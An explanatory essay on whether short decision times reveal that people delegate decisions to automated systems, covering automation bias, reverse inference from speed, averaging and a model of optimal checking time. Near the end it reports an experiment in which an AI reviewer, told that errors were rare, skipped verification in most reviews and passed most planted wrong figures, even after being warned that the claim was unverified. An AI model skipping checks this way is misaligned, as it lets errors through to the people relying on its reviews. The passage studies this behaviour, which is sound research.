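# Decision time as a sign that people hand decisions to automated systems

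## Delegation, reliance and the inference from speed

Many organisations give their staff an automated recommendation with each case and leave the final decision to a person. Software at a bank recommends refusing a loan, and a credit officer confirms or overrules the refusal. Software at a hospital flags a scan as suspicious, and a radiologist signs the report. The person is supposed to exercise judgement, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether this happens, because a radiologist who studied the scan and one who simply went along with the flag leave the same signature. The software often records the decision time (also called deliberation time or time-on-task), which runs from when a case appears on the screen to when the person enters a decision. Supervisors and critics tend to read a very short decision time as a sign that the person in effect handed the decision to the system.

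Suppose claims handlers at an insurance office need about a minute to decide a routine water-damage claim without automated recommendations. One handler uses a system that recommends paying or refusing, and she approves a claim eight seconds after it appears with a recommendation to pay. She may have approved it without looking at the claim, or she may have found the one line that settled it and agreed. She may even have read the file the day before, when it came in without a recommendation. The log would show eight seconds in each case, so any conclusion about how she decided requires other evidence or assumptions.

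### Handing over, taking advice, going along

Some delegation is explicit. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants tasks such as judging whether a hotel review was deceptive, together with a pool of ten AI systems. A participant could pick one of the systems and click "Delegate decision to AI", which completed the trial. Because the data include this click, researchers can identify the delegation without measuring decision time.

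Taking advice is different from delegating a decision, and it can look very fast. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice alone, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. The second choice took about half as long (54%) when the AI agreed with the participant as when it disagreed. A log of only the second choice would show people accepting a recommendation within seconds, but would leave out the time they had already spent weighing the case themselves. The second choice also took 26% longer for every doubling of the time a participant had spent on the first. One possible reason, offered in the paper, is that people who were unsure the first time gave the suggestion more thought.

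Implicit delegation lies between the two. A person formally decides, but adopts the recommendation without assessing the case. The person takes no explicit step to delegate, and the file records a human decision, which is why people use decision time as a sign of it. The idea is older than current AI. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on studies of simulated flying and other monitoring tasks, Skitka says her group's working assumption is that operators are in many cases "turning over decision making responsibility" to the machine.

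Implicit delegation has no sharp border, because people can assess a case more or less thoroughly. A handler who glances at the amount claimed, finds it small and accepts the recommendation has assessed the claim a little. In the strict sense, implicit delegation means that the person makes no assessment of their own, and a good deal of ordinary office work presumably involves at least some.

### Why delegation is not the same as overreliance

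Reliance, the broader term, means following a recommendation, whatever the person thought beforehand. Researchers measure it by how often people agree with the system or switch to its answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) used a similar measure. Its 260 participants could edit the scores that a hiring algorithm appeared to have given to job applicants, and more editing meant less reliance.

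Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation. Romeo and Conti (2025) instead treat it as an attitude in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, where they describe it as trust that exceeds what the system's accuracy warrants. The behavioural definition is easier to apply, because anyone who knows the right answers can count the wrong recommendations that people followed. It also allows separate scores for following good advice and resisting bad advice, as in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how higher stakes affect reliance.

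Handing a decision to a better judge may be sensible, so delegation is not always a fault. In one condition of their experiment, Erlei and colleagues gave participants enough information to identify the good systems, and participants did avoid the bad ones. They still delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that had a 90% chance of being right, which cost them around 20% on average compared with delegating everything. When the experiment hid the systems' quality and most of them were poor, participants made the opposite mistake and delegated when it hurt them.

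In Skitka's first study, students with an automated aid did better overall but often made errors when the aid failed. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Skitka arranged for it to stay silent on six events and give a wrong directive on six others, and she told the students that the aid could fail but their instruments were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Overall, they averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for students without the aid.

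A student who followed every direction from the aid and never looked at the instruments would have got 88 events right, almost as many as the aided students and more than the unaided students. Complete delegation would have meant overrelying on the aid in six events and missing six more, but in this task it would still have been a better policy than working alone. It might not be acceptable in a real cockpit, where one missed event can outweigh many caught ones. At best, decision time could help show whether a person delegated, but not whether delegating was wise.

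### Automation bias

Much of the worry about quick approvals comes from research on automation bias. The usual definition goes back to Kathleen Mosier and Skitka. As Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote it, people use the system's prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not report it, like the students who missed a gauge when the aid gave no prompt. A commission error is following a wrong directive without verifying it or despite other evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early example from a flight simulator, in which 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist prompted them to, compared with 25% who made the same error with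 a traditional checklist.

Automation bias is narrower than implicit delegation. Jovchevski and colleagues count a response as biased only if the person could have consulted evidence against the system's cue. A claims handler who approves a correct recommendation without reading it, on a claim with nothing suspicious in it, has delegated the decision but shown no automation bias, and she has made no error that anyone could count. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, accordingly ties omission and commission errors to imperfect aids.

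A long decision time does not show that a person judged independently, because people can examine the evidence and still defer to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, where they know of contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Weak automation bias should save time, but strong automation bias may not. An operator can read every instrument, see the conflict, hesitate for a minute and then defer to the machine. On the strict definition, she has not delegated implicitly, because she assessed the case, but she still followed the system's answer.

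Early human-factors researchers, who studied how people work with machines, looked at whether people checked the other information available to them and which errors they made, rather than at how long they took to decide. In Skitka's flight study, a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds if nobody reacted, and any response in that window, early or late, showed that the student had noticed. In her later scenario studies, she made the automated and the other information equally visible to find out whether people who follow a wrong directive have failed to look for contrary evidence or have seen it and discounted it. Decision time is a proxy (an indirect measure) for what these researchers tried to observe more directly.

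### The inference, and its backward step

Written out, the reasoning about the eight seconds goes like this:

1. A person who hands a decision to the system does less assessment of her own.
2. Less assessment takes less time.
3. This decision took little time.
4. So this person handed the decision to the system.

Lines 1 and 2 are largely right, at least as tendencies. Mei (2025) and four co-authors provide some direct support, having found that people inclined to pass decisions to others relied more on AI suggestions and spent less time reading the explanations. Together, the two lines predict that delegated decisions will tend to be fast. Line 4 reverses this prediction and treats speed as proof of delegation, which would be valid if delegation were the only thing that made decisions fast.

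In an earlier, similar debate about intuition, some psychologists proposed that choices people make quickly must be intuitive, because intuition is quick. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that predicting that an automatic process will be fast does not justify classifying a choice as automatic because it was fast. People also choose quickly when they find one option much better than the other.

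Experiments by Krajbich and colleagues show how badly inferring the way people decide from their speed can go wrong. In one, 25 people made 70 choices each between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices were faster, at about 2.8 seconds against 3.1. But the divisions on offer happened to favour selfishness, and participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, the difference in speed disappeared, so it was not evidence that selfishness is a reflex.

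They then produced such a difference on purpose. In data from 41 people choosing between $25 now and a larger sum later, immediate and delayed choices took about equally long. When the researchers kept only the trials from the same data in which taking the money now was attractive, immediate choices were reliably faster (1,152 milliseconds against 1,257). In a further experiment, on contributions to a common pot, they varied the cost of being generous and could replicate, remove or reverse an earlier finding that linked speed with generosity.

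These choices involved small sums of money and took a few seconds, so we can infer little about insurance claims from the sizes of the effects. But the same logic applies when the choice is whether to accept a recommendation rather than whether to be selfish. If the system is usually right and most claims are straightforward, most acceptances will be on straightforward claims and most rejections on difficult ones. Acceptances will then be faster on average, even in an office where every handler reads every file.

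How much a short time proves depends on how common short times are among people who did assess the case. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(handed over | fast) = P(fast | handed over) × P(handed over) / P(fast)

Suppose that claims handlers delegate 20 of every 100 decisions to an automated system, and that 18 of those 20 take under ten seconds. They assess the other 80 properly, but 24 of these are so plain that they also take under ten seconds. Only 18 of the 42 fast decisions (43%) were then delegated, so anyone who assumes that a fast decision was delegated will be wrong more often than right. Now suppose that handlers delegate just as often but the claims are harder, so that only 4 of the 80 assessed decisions are fast. The delegated share of fast decisions rises to 18 out of 22 (82%), which makes a fast decision decent evidence of delegation.

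### Four assumptions

To get from the eight seconds to the conclusion, then, one has to take several further things for granted.

One assumption is that the recorded time goes mainly into the handler's own assessment of the claim. But that time also includes reading the system's output and entering the answer. If her colleagues spend most of their minute typing a justification that the system fills in for her, typing accounts for most of the 52-second difference.

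It must also be true that only delegation shortens her own assessment. An easy claim, long practice, or a recommendation that points straight to the decisive document might also shorten it. Each would be a confound, another cause of shorter decision times that an observer can mistake for delegation.

Eight seconds is short compared with the minute that colleagues take without the system, and the inference assumes that this is the right comparison. Those colleagues may receive different claims, have less experience, or have to gather documents that the system has already put on her screen. Her eight seconds could also be compared with her own usual time on similar claims, or with the least time in which anybody could read the file. The three comparisons could lead to quite different conclusions about whether eight seconds is short.

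The last assumption is that she was free to take longer. A handler whose quota leaves ten seconds per claim will be fast whatever her attitude to the system, so the eight seconds a supervisor finds in the log may be a result of the quota. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue that errors by an operator with an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept of automation bias. They apply this to reports of military analysts who gave some AI-generated targets only a few seconds each. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, they argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias.

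## What a recorded decision time contains

When a claims handler works with an automated recommendation, her decision time is the sum of several activities:

decision time = reading the case + waiting for the system + reading and interpreting its output + checking + weighing + entering the answer

Interpreting is working out what the output means, for example what a score of 0.71 measures and whether it is high. Checking is comparing the recommendation with the documents to find errors, and weighing is making up one's mind. The handler's own assessment consists of reading the case, checking and weighing. Checking fits this group slightly less well because the recommendation influences where she looks, but she still has to look at the evidence.

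Suppose a handler needs 60 seconds to decide a water-damage claim without a recommendation. She then uses two versions of a system. One shows only "refuse" and a score, and she spends 30 seconds trying to work out why. The other names the policy clause it relies on, which she understands in 12 seconds. For simplicity, she never waits for the system and does no separate checking.

| | No recommendation | Unexplained output | Explained output |
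|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | 40 s | 25 s | 25 s |
| Interpreting the output | 0 s | 30 s | 12 s |
| Weighing | 15 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Entering the answer | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 60 s | 65 s | 47 s |
| Own assessment (reading and weighing) | 55 s | 30 s | 30 s |

Both versions of the output cut her own assessment by 25 seconds. But a supervisor who sees only the totals will find that the unexplained output slowed her down by 5 seconds and the explained output sped her up by 13. The supervisor may conclude that only the explained output weakened her judgement. The 18-second difference between the totals comes entirely from the time she spent interpreting the output. If the unexplained output had taken 25 seconds to interpret instead of 30, her logged total would have stayed at 60 seconds.

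She also did not delegate the claim in the strict sense with either version, because she still spent half a minute on it herself. These numbers are invented, and reading a real explanation can take more time than it saves. The sum also treats the steps as separate, but in real work people start making up their minds while they are still reading, and they read while the system is loading.

### Labelling what people do

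To find out how a recorded decision time divides up, someone has to go through the work and label it. Programmers who use AI assistants have often been studied this way, probably because their work happens on a screen and is easy to record.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code in grey text whenever the programmer paused. Each participant worked on a task for up to 20 minutes, then immediately watched a recording of their screen. The recording was cut into segments at the moments when a suggestion appeared or the participant accepted or rejected one. Participants gave each segment one of twelve labels, such as "writing new functionality" or "waiting for suggestion", and assigned 3,137 labels in total. They spent the most time thinking about and verifying suggestions, on average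 22.4% of the session, compared with about 14% writing new code and 4.2% waiting for suggestions.

The 22.4% figure for checking may be too low, because each segment could have only one label, and a segment in which someone checked a suggestion and then typed counted as typing. The share also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Because everybody used Copilot, we can't tell from the study what the checking replaced.

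*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared work with and without AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

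The tasks, tools and labels behind the 22.4% and 9% figures all differed, so the figures don't show that programmers had become less careful by 2025. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a study of programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud, reviewing the assistant's responses took longer than any other activity, at 11.7 of 61.1 minutes.

Newer assistants, called coding agents, plan and edit whole files on their own, which leaves the programmer more time to watch. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers working with such an agent on unfamiliar code, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. They sorted all the session time into fourteen activities, adapting a scheme from *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), and counted watching the agent work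 separately from inspecting its changes before accepting them. They also asked the developers to explain the resulting code.

One of the ten developers passed 112 of the 136 automated tests but scored zero for understanding, and told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This developer had spent 17.5% of the session writing prompts and 11.7% watching the agent. This single case shows that somebody can put in a long working session and still barely assess the result.

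Activity labels have limits too. Qiao and colleagues point out that an open window or a moving cursor doesn't prove that anybody is paying attention, and they suggest tracking people's eyes. Radiology studies that have done this show that the way people spend a reading can change in ways that the total reading time does not reveal. Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas of a mammogram and less at the rest of the breast. Their reading time did not increase, according to a trade-press summary, *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* (2025). In a small pilot with chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, computer marks on the image made the whole reading longer, although radiologists found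 the lesions sooner.

### When the clock starts and stops

Many AI systems display their answers word by word, so researchers have to decide whether to start timing at the first word or the last. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of a language model's prediction. They started timing when the prediction appeared for people who saw only that, and once the last word was on the screen for people who also got an explanation.

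Three times out of four there was no delay before a word, and otherwise the delay was a quarter of a second, so a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear. Participants could read it and study the student's details during that time without being timed. Recorded times in the explanation groups are therefore too short compared with those in the group that saw only a prediction. The clearest result holds despite this problem, since people who got extremely persuasive explanations were much slower to respond even with those seconds left out. The researchers report no such slowdown for the milder explanations, but the unrecorded seconds could have masked one.

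The choice of when to start the clock would also matter for the insurance handler. If the output and its explanation take 12 seconds to appear and she reads them as they appear, a clock that starts when the last word appears shows 35 seconds instead of 47.

When the clock stops matters just as much. The mammography study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* measured the time from the display of the images until the radiologist decided whether to flag the exam. The average was 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it. An earlier study had reported 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it. The newer times may be so much shorter because they exclude the time radiologists spent characterising what they had found. That exclusion doesn't obviously explain why radiologists were faster with AI in one study and slower in the other, and the researchers knew of no difference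 in method that would.

Decision time can also understate how carefully people check a suggestion if the measurement ends when they accept it. Mozannar and colleagues labelled cases where programmers accepted a Copilot suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so later. Programmers did this because accepted code has colour highlighting, which makes it easier to read, or because Copilot was offering a function one line at a time and a single line made little sense alone. They went back to verify the code immediately afterwards in 53% of these cases. Including this later work raised the average verification time for these suggestions from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds.

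Someone with only the acceptance times would have seen three-second approvals. Some of those might have been real delegation, since in the other 47% of cases the programmer did not check straight away, and perhaps never did. But the acceptance times alone could not distinguish these cases from the ones the programmer did check straight away. An insurance office has the same problem if handlers approve claims in the morning and recheck the doubtful ones before payments go out in the evening.

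### Idle time and very long times

If a handler takes a five-minute phone call with a claim open on her screen, the call adds five minutes to the claim's decision time. This idle time is hard to remove because software cannot readily distinguish a person who is thinking from a person who has left the room. *TutorTrace* (2026), a dataset of students learning to program with AI help, defines idleness as more than 15 seconds with "no events of any type" and reviewing code as a gap of at least six seconds between edits. A student who reads a difficult function for 20 seconds without touching anything fits both definitions. Human experts in that project watched replays of the sessions and could use their judgement, but an office log that automatically deleted every silent stretch of more than 15 seconds could delete the whole 25 seconds that the handler spends reading a claim, if the claim fits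 on one screen.

Researchers often deal with interruptions by dropping very long times instead. Marusich and colleagues dropped every trial that was more than three standard deviations above the participant's own average time, which removed 145 of 6,400 trials. Such rules are common but can fail when there are several interruptions, because the long times raise the average and standard deviation used to set the cut-off. Suppose a participant answers 19 trials in 10 seconds each and is interrupted for 300 seconds on one. The cut-off is then about 219 seconds, and the rule removes the interrupted trial. With two interruptions of 300 seconds among the 20 trials, the cut-off rises to about 307 seconds, and the rule removes neither.

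A cut-off like this also has a drawback for studying delegation. It removes only long times, including some from the decisions people thought about hardest, and keeps every suspiciously short one.

### Differences between people and between cases

A recorded decision time depends partly on how fast the person reads and how much reading the case needs. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, a study of three-dimensional breast scans, reports that AI support cut the average reading time from 41 to 36 seconds. Seven of the nine radiologists got faster with AI support when they had one set of display tools, and five did without those tools. Reading time fell most, by 30%, for the scans the AI rated least likely to show cancer.

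Those scans presumably have the least to see, and they are also where a radiologist would be most tempted to accept the AI's result without checking it. A short reading time could therefore mean either that there was little to see or that the radiologist deferred to the AI, and averaging over more scans of the same kind wouldn't show which. Comparing a radiologist's times with her own unaided times on similar scans would at least remove differences in reading speed between radiologists.

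Even random assignment doesn't always make the cases comparable. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues forecast how long each task would take without AI before the tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid it. The average forecast was 116 minutes for tasks that allowed AI and 106 for the rest. Before any adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, reanalysed the data in the preprint *Counting the Bandages* and found that adjusting for the forecasts reduces this to 24%. In an office that doesn't assign claims at random, the claims could easily differ more between handlers than these tasks did between groups.

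The published figure was not 24% either. It was 19%, and the remaining gap comes from the way of averaging.

### Averages that disagree

Decision times are skewed because they can't fall below zero, while a difficult claim can take many minutes. For example, five decisions of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 155 seconds have a mean of 40 seconds, although four of them took 15 seconds or less. Their median, the middle value, is 12 seconds. The total time that programmers spent verifying deferred suggestions, including the later checks, was also skewed, with a mean of 15.2 seconds and a median of 6.5.

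Researchers often take logarithms to reduce the influence of the long times. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so going from 10 to 20 seconds counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is about 19 seconds for the five decisions.

When researchers compare times with and without a system, the choice of average can reverse the result. For example, three claims might take 20, 60 and 180 seconds without a recommendation, and 31, 66 and 143 seconds with one. The total falls from 260 to 240 seconds, so the ratio of means shows an 8% decrease. But two of the three claims took longer, and the geometric mean ratio, which weights each claim's proportional change equally, shows an increase of about 11%.

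These three claims follow a formula in an example by Lijo, which covers a whole population of tasks. If T_B is the time a task takes unaided and T_A the time it takes with assistance, then

ln T_A = ln T_B + 0.1 − 0.3 (ln T_B − μ) + v

Here ln T_B follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and v is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The term multiplied by 0.3 slows short tasks down and speeds long ones up. Both that term and the noise average zero, so the geometric mean ratio is e^0.1, or 10.5% more time with assistance.

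The ratio of means compares the ordinary average of each set of times. When the logarithm of a time is normal with mean m and variance s², that average is e^(m + s²/2). The average unaided time is therefore e^(μ + 0.5). With assistance, the logarithms have mean μ + 0.1 and variance 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the average is e^(μ + 0.39). The ratio of assisted to unaided time is e^(−0.11), or 10.4% less time with assistance. Both results are correct, since a typical task takes longer with the tool but total time falls because the long tasks make up most of the hours.

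The developers' data contain a milder case. Averaging logarithms gives the published slowdown of 19%, while the ratio of means gives 24%. Lijo attributes the difference mainly to the wider spread of times with AI, which raises the ordinary mean more than the geometric one.

He recommends the ratio of means, because managers usually want to know how many hours a tool saves. A supervisor who wants to know whether staff are handing over decisions needs a different measure, because quick approvals lie at the short end of the distribution and none of these averages describes that end well. It would be more useful to count how many of a handler's decisions on comparable claims took less than, say, ten seconds. In the three-claim example, the entire saving comes from a claim that still took 143 seconds, which seems too long for an approval given without review.

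## How trust in a system changes the time spent checking it

A short decision time can indicate delegation only if people who trust a system spend less time on its recommendations. The best argument that they do is that checking takes time and helps only when the recommendation is wrong, so someone who thinks errors are rare expects little benefit from checking.

### Weighing the effort against the stakes

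In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance, or following an AI's advice even when it is wrong, is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain from a right answer, and go along with the AI if the effort seems too great.

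Across five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Participants who saw only the suggestion followed wrong ones more often in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). The drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), which take a lot of work to solve alone, but made no detectable difference in the smaller ones. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") helped no more than no explanation. In one exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. In a study of 114 people, participants overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents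 than when it earned one cent.

These results support the idea that effort and reward affect how carefully people check, at least in a low-stakes puzzle that some participants enjoyed. They don't show how trust affects checking, because the researchers tried to minimize its influence. For example, participants never learned how accurate the AI was overall and got no feedback during the main trials.

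The study also measured overreliance rather than checking time, and average checking time can fall even when more people check. Suppose tracing a large maze takes two minutes and a quarter of people do it, while following a drawn path takes 20 seconds and everyone does it. Drawing the path then reduces the average checking time from 30 seconds to 20, although four times as many people check.

### How long it pays to check

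Lijo adds trust and the minutes spent checking to this account in the preprint that reanalysed the software developers' data. He models checking as a search for an error that may not be there. He credits the mathematics to B. O. Koopman, who developed a theory of search for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Suppose a handler of complicated fire claims receives a recommendation with each file, and a share q of the recommendations are wrong. She sets aside V minutes to check each one. If there is an error, the chance that she finds it in that time is

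1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, she finds 63% of errors within five minutes and 86% within ten. Each further minute finds fewer, as one would expect from somebody who looks steadily without knowing where the error is.

An error she finds costs R minutes to repair. An error she misses costs c minutes later on, for her or for somebody else. Her expected cost per claim is therefore

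V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ)c

To see when she should stop, consider her position after V minutes. The chance that the recommendation is wrong and she has not noticed is q e^(−V/κ). If an unnoticed error is there, she finds it at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as the expected saving exceeds a minute, which holds until the chance of an unnoticed error has dropped to

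q† = κ/(c − R)

Setting q e^(−V/κ) equal to q† and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

If q is below q† from the start, the best choice is not to check at all.

Lijo's example sets κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The handler should check for 15.8 minutes if 20% of recommendations are wrong and for 4.3 minutes if 2% are. Every tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the check by κ ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above 0.85%.

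This is about as strong as the theoretical case for using decision time can get. The handler acts on the error rate she believes in, so with the costs fixed, her checking time falls steadily as her trust rises, reaching zero when she trusts the system enough to accept its output unchecked. A supervisor who knew κ, R and c, and could separate the handler's checking time from everything else in the log, could use the formula to work out the error rate the handler believes in. For example, a checking time of 4.3 minutes would mean she believes about 2% of recommendations are wrong.

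### Justified and excessive trust

The supervisor would still not know whether the handler is right that the system errs 2% of the time. The table compares three handlers with Lijo's costs. The first two use a system that errs 20% of the time, but one of them believes it errs only 2% of the time. The third uses a system that does err 2% of the time, and she knows it.

| | Accurate belief, old system | Excessive trust, old system | Accurate belief, better system |
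|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Believed error rate | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Checking time per claim | 15.8 min | 4.3 min | 4.3 min |
| Average repair time per claim | 1.9 min | 1.2 min | 0.1 min |
| Missed errors per 1,000 claims | 8.5 | 85 | 8.5 |
| Expected cost per claim, including missed errors | 22.8 min | 56.3 min | 9.5 min |

Excessive trust and justified trust both cut checking time by 11.5 minutes, so checking time alone cannot distinguish them. Counting missed errors can, because the handler who trusts too much misses ten times as many as either of the other handlers. An office could count missed errors by auditing finished claims or by planting errors in advance. The over-trusting handler also spends about a minute more per claim on repairs, on average, than the handler with the better system, because there are still more errors to find and fix. A supervisor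 could easily overlook that difference among claims of varying length.

The two handlers with accurate beliefs miss the same number of errors per 1,000 claims, although one has a far better system, because both stop checking when the chance of an unnoticed error falls to 0.85%. In this model, a better system saves a careful user time but doesn't change the accuracy of her finished work until the system's error rate falls below 0.85%. At that point she no longer checks, and further improvements to the system make her work more accurate.

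In the model, a handler whose system errs 0.5% of the time is right to spend no time checking, which is delegation in the strict sense. But it is harder for her to know that the error rate is low enough to justify this. Lijo calculates that she would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. If she has only never noticed an error, her evidence is much weaker, especially if she rarely looks.

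Excessive distrust also wastes time, but less than excessive trust does. With these numbers, believing that the system errs ten times more often than it does adds 11.5 minutes of checking per claim. The extra checking prevents some errors, so the net loss is about 7 minutes, compared with 33.5 minutes for overtrusting the system by the same factor.

### What holds for other kinds of search

The logarithm in the formula depends on the assumption that an error that hasn't been found yet is equally likely to turn up in each minute of checking. In practice, the chance may fall over time because handlers look in the obvious places first, or it may start at zero because a handler needs ten minutes to understand a file before she can spot anything.

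Lijo tried both types of detection curve, which show the chance of having found an error after a given time. The logarithmic law failed because a tenfold improvement in the system no longer always cut checking time by the same number of minutes. For users with accurate beliefs, the share of all outputs that went out with a missed error was no longer constant either. But in all 12 comparisons, users who trusted the system too much spent no more time checking than users with accurate beliefs and missed at least as many errors. In 11 of the 12, they spent less time checking and missed more errors.

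He also proves that, for any detection curve, lowering the handler's believed error rate never gives her a reason to switch from a short check to a long one. The expected benefit of the extra minutes is the believed error rate, times c − R, times the extra chance of finding an error. Lowering the believed error rate reduces that benefit but doesn't change the cost of the extra minutes. Her choice may stay the same, for example if the only sensible options are to read the whole file or none of it.

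The result therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A supervisor who used the formula to infer a handler's belief from her checking time would get the wrong answer if the detection curve were wrong. The proof also assumes that the handler minimises expected costs and decides in advance how long to check. If she instead stops at the first error, the logarithmic formula changes again. In that case, the share of all claims that go out with a missed error falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the system's error rate rises from 2% to 30%.

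### A small test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the predictions in an experiment with AI models, not people, as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-drafted briefs containing nine financial figures, some of which he had deliberately made wrong. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' filings one at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Lijo used the number of lookups as the measure of effort. In the reviewer's instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours, so a full check (27 minutes) saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

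In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer looked something up in every review and let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, made none at all in 29 of the 40 reviews, and let 9 of the 12 wrong figures through. Using the stated times for lookups and missed errors, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

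For a separate batch, the reviewer was accurately told that the error rate was 2%, and again skipped checking in about three quarters of the reviews. It would be hard to tell this batch from the one where the reviewer was misinformed by lookup counts alone. At a 2% error rate, this batch was too small to contain even one wrong figure, so the reviewer missed no errors by skipping checks.

Given truthful error rates, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, switching between the two near the 4.5% break-even point rather than following the smooth formula. Warnings had little effect. In another 40 reviews, the instructions again gave an error rate of 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of these, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then looked nothing up.

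In the main comparison and the reviews with the warning, the reviewer missed errors only when it had not opened any line that would have exposed the mistake. Whenever it opened such a line, it corrected the figure. People may be less consistent, since according to some accounts of automation bias they can see contrary evidence and still defer. They are also seldom told the cost of an error in writing. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in one AI model that received explicit costs, but it does not show that claims handlers behave this way.

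### Checking less without trusting more

Lijo's formula contains other quantities besides the believed error rate, and changing them also shortens checking. One is κ. If the system starts quoting the relevant policy clause and thereby halves the time it takes to find an error, the best checking time at a 20% error rate falls from 15.8 minutes to 9.6. Missed errors fall too, from 8.5 per thousand claims to 4.2. The handler has become faster and more accurate while trusting the system exactly as much as before. (If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, halving κ lengthens checking instead, from about 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking has become worth more of her time.)

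Checking time also depends on c, the time lost to a missed error. Suppose the office loses 600 minutes to each error but the handler herself loses only 60, because another department deals with the complaints. Her personal q† is then 5/50, or 10%. She checks for 3.5 minutes where the office would want 15.8, and misses 100 errors per thousand claims. Although she knows that the system is wrong a fifth of the time, her log and her record of missed errors look much like those of the handler who trusts it too much. Lijo notes a similar ambiguity in an experiment with consultants, who were faster and more often wrong with GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They may have trusted it too much or had little reason to check.

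*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap between the worker's interests and the institution's. A worker decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an AI, and how carefully to check the AI's work if she delegates. In the paper's example, she would get the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the institution, which also counts only 30% of her effort.

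If doing the task herself takes her 3 units of effort, delegating without verification saves those 3 and loses 1.4 in expected success, so she comes out 1.6 ahead. The institution loses 2.6 and gains 0.9, which leaves it 1.7 worse off. If she is poor at spotting errors, verifying the AI's work isn't worth her effort either. Her beliefs about the AI are accurate throughout. In the model, overestimating the AI makes the problem worse, as does a limit on her time, which can rule out doing the task herself.

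The model also predicts that a small difference in skill can move a worker from doing everything herself to delegating everything, or from delegating without checking to checking thoroughly. Two workers with nearly the same ability and the same opinion of the system could therefore have very different decision times.

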